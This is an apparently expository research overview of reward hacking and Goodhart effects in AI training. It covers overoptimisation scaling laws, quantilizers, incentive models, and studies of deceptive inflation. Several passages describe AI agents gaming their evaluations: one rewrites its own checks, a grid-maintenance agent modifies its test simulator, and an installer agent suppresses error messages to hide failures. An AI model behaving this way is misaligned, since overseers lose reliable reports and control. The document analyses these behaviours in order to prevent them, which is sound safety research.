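Suppose the proxy points east and the true goal points north-east. A step south-south-east improves the proxy slightly but moves away from the goal. Some such step exists whenever the two directions differ, which is why no proxy of practical use is unhackable. But an optimiser need not take that step. If it starts in the interior and follows the proxy's direction, each kilometre it moves east also takes it 0.7 km towards the goal.

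The true reward can start to fall when the optimiser reaches a face of the solid, which acts as a wall. If the wall runs south-south-east, following it still leads slightly east, so the proxy keeps rising. Each kilometre now adds 0.38 to the proxy and takes 0.38 away from the true reward. This happens because the optimiser can no longer raise the proxy in a way that also serves the goal, not because the proxy has changed. Each further wall changes the path again and may cause another decline, though this is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small.

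To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and trained systems on proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends heavily on how they generated the rewards, and real designers do not choose proxies at random. Still, it shows that a decline is common but not the usual result.

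*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any degree of misspecification, however small, a catastrophic proxy exists. But it acknowledges that the proxy in the proof is "not particularly natural" and that natural ones may do well.

### The 2022 measurements

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

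They expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, the formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

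The number of samples at which the gold score peaks is very sensitive to β, because the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows very slowly with n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then checked it on up to 60,000 and found that it still fit.

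β decreased smoothly as reward models got larger, roughly with the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size. A larger reward model could therefore withstand more optimisation and reach a higher peak. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the language model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. They interpret the shortfall in α as regressional Goodhart. The formulas only describe the curve, so they can't establish either interpretation.

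Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which helps to separate the effect of capability from that of optimisation pressure. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. In this range, then, the more capable model did not exploit the reward model any more than the weaker one. Two sizes are limited evidence, however, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold once models are strong enough to manipulate the score deliberately.

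The design also misses any mistakes that the gold model and the proxies share, because these create no gap between them. They may share some because they came from the same family of models. The experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what the developers want.

### Curves with other shapes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimise, even though they train a language model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits the paper's results, which use the share of comparisons that a model won with GPT-4 as the judge in place of a gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

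In the 2022 results, the amount of preference data has a less regular effect than the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a scaling law that includes the amount of data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarises the analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) as allowing four patterns: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect proxy can produce any of these, depending on where its errors lie. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "inevitable"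 for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, but that word is misleading on its own.

Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two proxies. When one proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n selection raises average quality from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight samples, then lowers it towards 0.1. The other proxy overrates the most common output, which is also the worst. Quality drops to 0.18 with the best of two samples and to 0.05 with the best of four, so no amount of selection is safe. The last shape occurs when a proxy overrates common bad outputs but correctly ranks a few rare, excellent ones highest.

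A supervisor who expects the true result to rise and then fall may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a small trial. An early improvement doesn't show that a decline is coming, and an early decline may mean that the proxy was never useful.

### Stopping early or changing the proxy

The obvious remedy is to stop training before the true result starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometry. The supervisor must first set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. Training then stops once a unit of movement raises the proxy by less than sin θ times as much as a unit of movement straight along the proxy would.

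In the compass example θ is 45°, so the optimiser stops when its rate of gain falls below sin θ, which is about 0.71. Walking east gains at the full rate of 1, so the optimiser continues. Along the wall the rate is only 0.38, so it stops at the corner. The rule works because a rate of at least sin θ means the path is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. The goal's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so the path is at most 90° from the goal's direction and the true reward cannot fall.

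The rule prevented a decline in all of their runs, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle θ could suffer, even though the actual goal might have kept improving. If the supervisor sets θ too low, the rule can fail to prevent a decline. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgements.

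Neth considers a less demanding version, in which the supervisor stops when the true result is getting worse and then looks for a better proxy. The supervisor needs to know only whether the true result is improving or worsening. Even that can be hard to learn in time, and the software company might wrongly blame the optimisation for a rise in crashes that a new operating system caused. Wahi notes that Khalaf and colleagues' method for tuning best-of-n selection also needs an independent source of information about the true reward.

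Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the system hold constant every feature the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. The other is to keep changing the proxy so that it covers the features that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. With both remedies, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that the supervisor would need to measure every feature, and its effect on true utility, to know which ones to include, and a supervisor who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

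### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how strongly the proxy can influence the choice. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of an ordinary distribution of outputs, instead of taking the output with the highest score. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would have been without selection.

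In Gans's example, choosing at random from the top half raises the chance of the third output from 2% to only 4%. Average quality is 0.88, higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. Choosing from the top 2%, however, produces the third output every time and lowers the average to 0.4. To choose q, a supervisor therefore has to know roughly how common the bad outputs are.

The guarantee is also useful only if the ordinary distribution is already tolerable. In Wahi's second example, the overrated output makes up half of all samples, so a quantilizer that draws from the top half produces nothing else and the average quality falls to zero. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because it only limits expected harm to twice an already large amount. Even when a quantilizer works, it rarely finds outputs much better than those the original system already produced.

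### Penalties for correlated proxies

Most penalties limit how far the system moves from its starting behaviour, but that distance is a poor measure of danger. Wahi compares two small sets of possible changes to a model. KL divergence reaches 0.28 in the first set, where the change only reduces how often the model produces an output that the proxy overrates. It reaches 0.013 in the second, but the proxy exaggerates the true result by more because the change makes that output more common. A KL penalty can also fail outright when rewards have heavy tails.

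Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a system for moving away from a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explains that their penalty depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and grows as r falls. Their method defines reward hacking as doing worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. It measures movement by the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive than KL divergence to behaviour that was rare under the reference policy and has become common.

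Liu and colleagues go a step further and optimise for the worst true reward that the correlation allows. They measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Write p for the new policy's average proxy reward on this scale and χ² for its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The improvement in the true reward is then at least

$$r\,p \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

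The first term is the part of the proxy's gain that the correlation supports. The second covers whatever the proxy fails to track. This part can get worse for the supervisor, but how much worse is limited by how far the new policy departs from the old one in ways that the proxy's gain does not account for.

For Gans's three outputs, where r is 0.88, the formula gives an improvement of 0.10 in average quality for the best of 4 samples and a loss of 0.28 for the best of 100. Both figures equal the actual results because, with only three outputs, the true quality happens to be the worst case that the correlation allows. In a larger problem, the bound would usually be lower than the actual result. Still, a supervisor who knew the correlation and the original sampling probabilities could have ruled out the best of 100 without inspecting the third output.

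Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and a tomato-watering game, and on a language model. The method achieved better worst-case results than the earlier penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and gives a stronger guarantee when that assumption holds. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training, the situation Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes.

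The bound also applies only to behaviour that the reference policy sometimes tries. If that policy never takes an action, the correlation carries no information about the action, and the worst case for it is unlimited. Finally, someone has to supply r. Liu and colleagues trained at several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose monitoring. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r, and a supervisor who overestimates it will get a penalty that is too weak.

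## What changes when the system being scored can influence its score?

The two remaining kinds of Goodhart effect arise when someone interferes with whatever produces the score. The supervisor does this in the causal kind, and an agent with different aims does it in the adversarial kind.

### Raising the score and leaving the goal alone

Suppose the software company counts complaints to its help desk, because unreliable products get more of them. If it keeps only the products with the fewest complaints, its range becomes more reliable on average. If it hides the complaint form instead, the count may fall just as far, but the software crashes as often as before. The company's past records show the same correlation between crashes and complaints in both cases. That correlation exists because crashes cause complaints, but hiding the form reduces complaints directly.

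Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a supervisor can intervene. The first is an intermediary, a step on the path from the goal to the metric, such as the complaint form. The second is the metric itself, and editing the complaint count would be metric manipulation of this kind. The third is a shared cause of the metric and the goal. In their example, pupils' marks on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. A teacher who trains everyone in exam technique may raise both marks, but the remaining differences between pupils have other sources, so one mark becomes a poorer guide to the other. The pupils may be no worse off, but the teacher loses information that would have helped with the next decision.

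Causal Goodhart can occur even when a regulator makes no mistake about how the world works. The regulator might understand the wind perfectly and put windmills where it blows hardest, but enough windmills will slow the wind, and the old measurements will no longer apply.

### Agents with aims of their own

Adversarial Goodhart requires the system's aims to differ from its supervisor's, but it doesn't require malice. For example, a payments agent may rewrite its own checks to raise its score without trying to harm the company or its customers.

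Manheim and Garrabrant first model a case in which the supervisor offers the agent no reward. They call it Campbell's law:

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad\qquad M_A = G_A \times X$$

The supervisor (R, for regulator) selects on its true goal plus an error X. The agent (A) knows this and, before the supervisor selects, selects on its own goal multiplied by X.

Suppose a contractor supplies builds to the software company and wants it to adopt ones that use the contractor's paid database. The company's tests overrate half the builds and underrate the other half, and half of each group use the database. The contractor submits only the overrated builds that use the database and the underrated builds that don't. The company picks from the top scorers, which are mostly overrated builds, and every overrated build submitted uses the database. The company will therefore probably pick a build that uses the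 database, even though only half of the submitted builds do, the same share as before the contractor filtered them.

The contractor never changed the tests and only had to know which builds they overrate. The company's reliability is no worse in this example, because the filter doesn't select for it. The company loses if the database is bad for it in some way, such as being slow. The harm from this kind of selection therefore depends on how far the two sets of aims conflict.

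### Cobras and rats

When the supervisor rewards the agent for a high metric, the agent's goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant write the new goal as the old goal plus the metric, M_R. This gives the agent a reason to look for anything that raises the metric, including causes the supervisor ignored because they had always been constant. They call this the cobra effect, after a story in which the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

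The story that people bred cobras to collect a bounty is probably a legend. According to Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Madras government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes in about a year, then halved the bounty and restricted it to cobras in May 1873. That September, a newspaper mentioned an allegation of breeding but cast doubt on it in the same sentence. When officials consulted the Bombay Natural History Society in 1887, its secretary called breeding for the reward "highly improbable". The investigation found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and traced the term "cobra effect" to a book published in 2001.

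Hanoi in 1902 is a better-documented case. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), the historian describes how the French authorities tried to keep out bubonic plague by paying for dead rats. Officials did not want thousands of carcasses, so they paid for tails. The daily count rose from about 500 to more than 20,000. Officials then noticed live rats without tails outside the city, and later found rat farms in suburban villages and a trade in rats from across northern Vietnam. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, farming was the ignored cause. Before the bounty, nobody had a reason to farm rats, so a tail was good evidence of one fewer rat in the sewers.

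They also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects harder. If the company rewards the payments agent for each check its module passes, the agent might write 1,000 versions and submit the one that scores highest. The agent has not tampered with anything, but the company now faces the regressional and extremal effects of a selection it did not make and may not know about.

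### Is the adversarial category too broad?

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful. It adds that the regressional and extremal kinds are defined statistically, while the adversarial kind depends on who is involved, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The post largely accepts the second problem as unavoidable but proposes dividing the adversarial category further.

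The post distinguishes between a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place and one that pushes the wrong way locally. If a tax takes 10% of incomes up to $50,000 and 15% of the whole of any higher income, earning one extra dollar costs about $2,500 in extra tax. The post also describes a software agent that was learning to cross a room. Its rewards were mostly negative, and leaving the room ended the exercise without a penalty, so it learned to leave. In a third group of cases, the agent corrupts the information that reaches the supervisor, as when executives whose bonuses depend on earnings inflate their earnings statements.

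These cases need different remedies. A better tax schedule fixes the first example, but no bonus formula based on reported earnings is safe from someone who writes the reports. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) makes finer distinctions, describing five modes of failure. In two of them, nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Accidental steering happens when several parties together push a system further than any of them expected, as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Coordination failure happens when parties with compatible goals waste resources competing. In the other three, an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model, feeds the victim false or filtered evidence, or takes control of the system the victim runs on.

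Adversarial failures all work through one of the other three kinds of failure, so the label "adversarial" mainly identifies who caused the failure and why. That is useful because fixing one chance error doesn't change the others, whereas an agent with its own aims will respond to a fix by looking for another gap.

### Effort moves to what the supervisor measures

An agent can cause harm by working harder on the measured part of a job, even without tampering or filtering. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrow skills in the tests.

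In their model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. Suppose an extra unit of either tested or untested teaching is worth 1, and each extra unit of tested teaching displaces 0.8 units of untested teaching. The best bonus for tested teaching is then only 0.2, even if the test measures it perfectly. If untested teaching is worth twice as much, the extra tested teaching does more harm than good.

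The best bonus can also be zero. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without such attention, that the builder finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, and that people will do some work for a fixed wage and divide their time as asked. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's effort into punctuality, so a fixed wage is best. They argue that this helps explain why employment contracts contain so few performance incentives.

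Their other remedies change the job instead of the pay. An employer can restrict competing activities, or split the work into one job with easily measured tasks and strong incentives and another with the hard-to-measure tasks. The software company could reward one agent for the speed of its code and have a second agent, with no speed bonus, review security. Splitting the work only helps if the tasks can be separated, and the first agent may still write code that nobody could secure.

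### A model of AI agents under incomplete evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their first four axioms are that quality has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's resources are finite. The fifth, which matters only for agents with tools, is that some tools interact in ways that create new dimensions of quality.

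The supervisor values quality i at w_i for each unit, and the evaluation rewards it at r_i. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the supervisor's own priorities, which training may have instilled to some degree. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising total quality with these effective weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

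Wang and Huang define the distortion index, D_i, as the ratio of a quality's effective weight to its true weight, w̃_i/w_i. Every unscored quality has the lowest possible index, 1 − λ.

Consider two qualities, speed and security, that the company values equally at 1 per unit. Only speed has a score, also worth 1 per unit, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are 1 for speed and 0.2 for security. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first units of effort achieve the most. The agent divides its effort so that one more unit would add the same weighted amount to either quality:

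$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{e_1}} = \frac{0.2}{2\sqrt{e_2}}, \quad\text{so}\quad e_2 = 0.04\,e_1$$

About 96% of the effort goes to speed.

| | Effort on speed | Effort on security | Total true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of 100 units | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Agent's split of 100 units | 96.2 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| Agent's split of 200 units | 192.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 |

The agent's split of 100 units produces about 17% less true value than the best split. Doubling the budget leaves that percentage unchanged, but true value still rises, and both security and speed improve. So this part of the theory accounts for persistent waste but not for a system that gets worse for its supervisor as it gets more capable.

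### What the proof rests on

Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into unscored qualities, and that the total true value falls short of the best possible. The proof holds if every quality gets some effort under both the system's split of effort and the best one. Without that condition there may be no loss, because the best split may put all effort into the scored quality.

Wang and Huang present the result as following from axioms that no alignment researcher could deny, but it depends mostly on a further assumption, the formula for the effective weights. That formula gives extra weight only to scored qualities, so the underinvestment follows almost immediately. The model also assumes that work on one quality does nothing for another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the loss shrinks when qualities improve together, as they would if careful programming made code both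 faster and safer.

The distortion index is the more original part. Developers can inspect a reward model, and often differentiate it, so they could estimate r_i before release and predict which qualities an agent will neglect. For instance, if raters struggle to distinguish an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward model will overvalue pleasing the user, and the theory predicts flattery. But an index is informative only in comparison with the others, so one of the paper's corollaries, that a scored quality with D below 1 gets too little effort, is wrong. If the reward for speed in the example is 0.5 instead of 1, its index drops to 0.6, yet the agent still puts 90% of its effort into speed, when 50% would be best.

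### Why more tools could mean less coverage

An agent with T tools can use each one well or badly, and it can also combine them well or badly. The number of pairs grows with the square of T. If at least a fraction α of the pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Suppose a fifth of the pairs interact and the company can afford one check for each tool. With 10 tools there are 19 qualities, and the checks cover 53% of them. With 100 tools there are 1,090 qualities and coverage falls to 9%, and with 1,000 tools it is about 1%. Connecting each new tool costs about the same, but testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time. Wang and Huang prove that if covering each quality has a minimum cost, coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

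They then claim, citing their first result, that distortion must therefore keep growing. That result shows that there is a loss, but not that the loss grows as coverage falls, and in their own model it need not. In the example above with many equally valued qualities, the loss is 17% when the evaluation covers half of them and peaks at about 25% when it covers a sixth. At 1% coverage the loss is only 7%, because the score covers too few qualities to draw much effort. If the score's total weight instead stays fixed and is concentrated on fewer and fewer qualities, the loss does keep growing, to about 88% at 1% coverage. The claim therefore needs an extra assumption about how developers set the weights.

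One evaluator could judge the whole job at once with a single score, provided that the score responds to every quality in the right proportion. It doesn't have to list the qualities separately. Wang and Huang argue that a single score is one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator, so its coverage is only 1/N. This is unconvincing because the supervisor's objective in their model is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that maximised it would make no errors of allocation. A month's trial with real customers would pick up some interactions between tools that no engineer had thought of, though it would be slow and noisy.

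Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose one that would give the same model more and more tools and measure the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

### Two conjectures about more capable agents

So far, the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime and contrast it with a Campbell regime, in which the agent uses some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that the agent puts all its resources into production until its capability passes a threshold, above which it benefits from degrading the evaluation. They also conjecture that the supervisor's welfare may fall as the agent becomes more capable over some range above that threshold.

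An invented example shows how a larger budget can raise an agent's score while lowering the value of its work. An agent with a budget B does work worth √B, and its score normally equals that value. If it uses 10 units of its budget to make its work harder to check, its score comes out 50% too high. The score is then 1.5√(B − 10), which exceeds √B once B is more than 18. The agent starts to deceive the evaluator at that point, and the true value of its work drops from 4.2 to 2.8. The value returns to 4.2 only when B reaches 28. An agent with a budget of 25 is therefore worse for the supervisor than one with a budget of 17, although its score is higher.

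The example has a threshold because the agent gives up a fixed amount to confuse the evaluator, while the benefit of doing so grows with the agent's output. If that amount grew at the same rate as the benefit, there would be no threshold. If the agent also gave enough weight to the true value, it would cross the threshold later or never.

Wang and Huang present these as unproved conjectures. They argue for the threshold on the grounds that a weak agent gains so much from each extra unit of production that it has nothing to spare, whereas a strong agent has used up its best opportunities. They admit that this doesn't establish a single crossing point. A larger gap is that an agent in the model as written would never spend resources to reduce coverage, because a quality that loses its score also loses the extra weight the score gave it, which lowers the agent's payoff. The conjecture needs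 the agent to benefit somehow from weaker evaluation, as it does from the inflated score in the invented example, but the paper doesn't specify such a benefit.

Both conjectures also assume that the evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that capable agents produce longer and more complex work. That is often true, but a capable agent can also write simpler code or supply a proof that a computer can check. They also measure capability by the size of the agent's budget, which leaves out the possibility that a stronger system improves at manipulation faster than at its job.

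Wang and Huang describe the threshold as the first economic formalisation of the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the agent's objective stays fixed while the relative returns to production and manipulation change. This makes the idea easier to study, but so far they have only described a plausible mechanism and have not proved a theorem.

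### Paying an auditor

If misbehaviour depends on its returns relative to those of good behaviour, a supervisor can try to change the returns. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow from the economics of law enforcement. One model, the solver, answers a question, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to check the answer. Training rewards both models. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not either model reasons about rewards.

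In the simplest version, a bad answer gives the solver an extra benefit t, and passing an audit is worth d more than failing one. The auditor earns c for catching a bad answer, pays k for each audit, and loses f for a false alarm. Each party is indifferent between its options when

$$P(\text{audit}) = \frac{t}{d} \qquad\qquad P(\text{good answer}) = \frac{c-k}{c+f}$$

If t is 0.5, d is 2, c is 1, k is 0.1 and f is 0.5, the auditor checks 25% of answers, and 60% of answers are good. Doubling the solver's penalty gap, d, halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. The harsher penalty makes bad answers less attractive, so the auditor finds fewer of them and checks less often, until bad answers become worthwhile again. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch instead raises the share of good answers to 76%.

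This balance is unstable because each model keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a controller that switches between eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair has been doing on separate test problems. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver could write a program or abstain, and the auditor could either abstain or write one test intended to expose a bug.

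With the controller, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. That share ended at about 60% to 62% under two fixed reward schemes and under training without a trained auditor. One of the fixed schemes failed as the theory predicts. The solver improved, good programs became common, and partway through training the auditor flagged nothing 99.7% of the time.

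On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the controller's solver submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward. But it also abstained much more and solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the untrained model on the supervisor's own scale of values. Its abstentions were well chosen, since it got 99% of the tasks it would have skipped wrong when Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer them.

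The evidence comes from one training run per method on a small model. More importantly, the controller had access to the true results, because the programming problems came with trusted tests. The method redirects effort well when a supervisor can measure what it wants on a sample of cases, but the supervisor can't do this for the hardest problems.

Agarwal and colleagues propose random review for such cases. A judge, such as a person or a structured debate between models, examines every answer that the auditor flags and a random fraction of the rest. Neither model knows which answers the judge will see, and both can be penalized for a missed error. Here a harsher penalty does help, because the supervisor sets a minimum review rate that the auditor cannot lower. Suppose the auditor never flags anything, and the judge rejects 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. With t at 0.5 and d at 2,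 deterring bad answers requires reviewing about 29% of all answers. With d at 20, about 3% is enough.

These figures depend on the gap between 90% and 5%. The gap narrows if the solver learns to write bad answers that look good to the judge. Once the judge rejects good and bad answers equally often, no penalty or review rate can deter the solver from writing bad ones.

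## Why might the supervisor's signal become deceptive at high capability?

A deceptive trap is a condition in which the supervisor's readings improve while the true result worsens, so that following the signal makes matters worse. Heavy selection can create one by accident, when it turns up a rare output that the proxy overrates. The worry about highly capable systems is that they could create one systematically, because a system that understands its supervisor better has more ways to raise the readings without improving the result. The argument has five steps:

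1. The supervisor rewards what it believes about the result, because it cannot observe the result itself.
2. A weak system can usually make the supervisor believe that it did well only by doing well.
3. A system that knows things its supervisor doesn't know can also score by shaping the supervisor's beliefs, for example by hiding a failure.
4. Training reinforces whichever behaviour scores higher, and shaping beliefs is sometimes cheaper than doing the work.
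5. The supervisor would normally discover the failure from its readings, but those are the readings that training has pushed up.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count and test results look fine while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

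The second and fourth steps are generalisations with exceptions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated robot that was trained from human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human judges rewarded it. This system was weak and needed only luck and reinforcement to deceive them. Deception is also not always easier than honest work, especially when the work is easy. Greater capability lets a system deceive in more situations. A system that understands its supervisor's blind spots can exploit them on its first attempt at a new task, including some that nobody has seen exploited before.

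### When the supervisor's mistakes are predictable

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, a page on the reference website Arbital, describes an overseer that gives each output a score M, its estimate of the true value G. Maximising M is as good as maximising G if M is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent can't predict the overseer's mistakes.

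A noisy overseer can be adequate by this standard. If a code reviewer misjudges every module by a random amount, the payments agent can raise its expected score only by writing better code. But if the agent knows that the reviewer never opens the configuration files, it can put its shortcuts there.

An overseer that is smarter than the agent can still misjudge the agent's output, because the agent produced it and can know more about it. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and submits only part of the grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution probably differs from the agent's, so it can't easily tell whether the submitted part belongs to a valid solution. Or suppose the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. If it can't detect such messages, it has to give the same score to pictures with and without them.

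### A hidden error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a supervisor sees only part of what an agent did. In its main example, an agent is installing software and the supervisor judges the agent by the log. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can try to install a second package normally, try with a command that suppresses error messages, or stop.

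Suppose a successful installation is worth 11 in total, stopping is worth 1, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the supervisor dislikes concealment. An installation attempt succeeds half the time. If the log mentions the driver and nothing else, the supervisor thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. The supervisor therefore values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

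| Agent's choice | How it looks on average | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Attempt, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt, hiding errors | 4.5 | 3.0 |

An agent that doesn't know how to suppress errors will attempt the installation openly, which is also the best choice for the supervisor, but an agent that knows how will learn to hide them. The supervisor's reading then rises from 3.5 to 4.5, while the true value falls from 3.5 to 3.0. Both agents are judged the same way and trained for the same amount, so the whole difference comes from what the agent can do. This is a small, concrete example of the capability threshold that Wang and Huang conjectured.

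Lang and colleagues say an agent shows deceptive inflation when it causes the supervisor to overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and also appears to perform better than that policy.

A more suspicious supervisor would prevent this deception. If the supervisor believes there is more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log hides a failure, the agent does better by showing errors. If the supervisor knew that this agent always hides its failures, it would be certain that a silent log hid one, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. In general, apparent and true performance agree on average if the supervisor knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the environment. The deception therefore depends on the supervisor's beliefs lagging behind the agent's behaviour.

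But suspicion can also make training favour the wrong action. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the supervisor is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop, which is worth 1, but the supervisor values stopping at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the supervisor values it correctly, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent gives up true value so that the supervisor won't underestimate how well it did. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

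They prove that these are the only two possibilities when the log depends on what happened without any randomness. The proof is nearly bookkeeping, because on average

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

If training finds a policy that looks better than the best one but does worse, the supervisor either overestimates it more than the best one (deceptive inflation) or underestimates it less (overjustification). The theorem classifies these failures but doesn't establish how common they are, and it applies even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

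One possible repair is to give the training algorithm information about what the supervisor can't see, so that it can interpret the supervisor's choices correctly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples. The agent learned the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the 50% case above, it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the suppressing command, so even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the supervisor, the algorithm could infer only an average of the values of the two cases.

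### Asking the system what it knows

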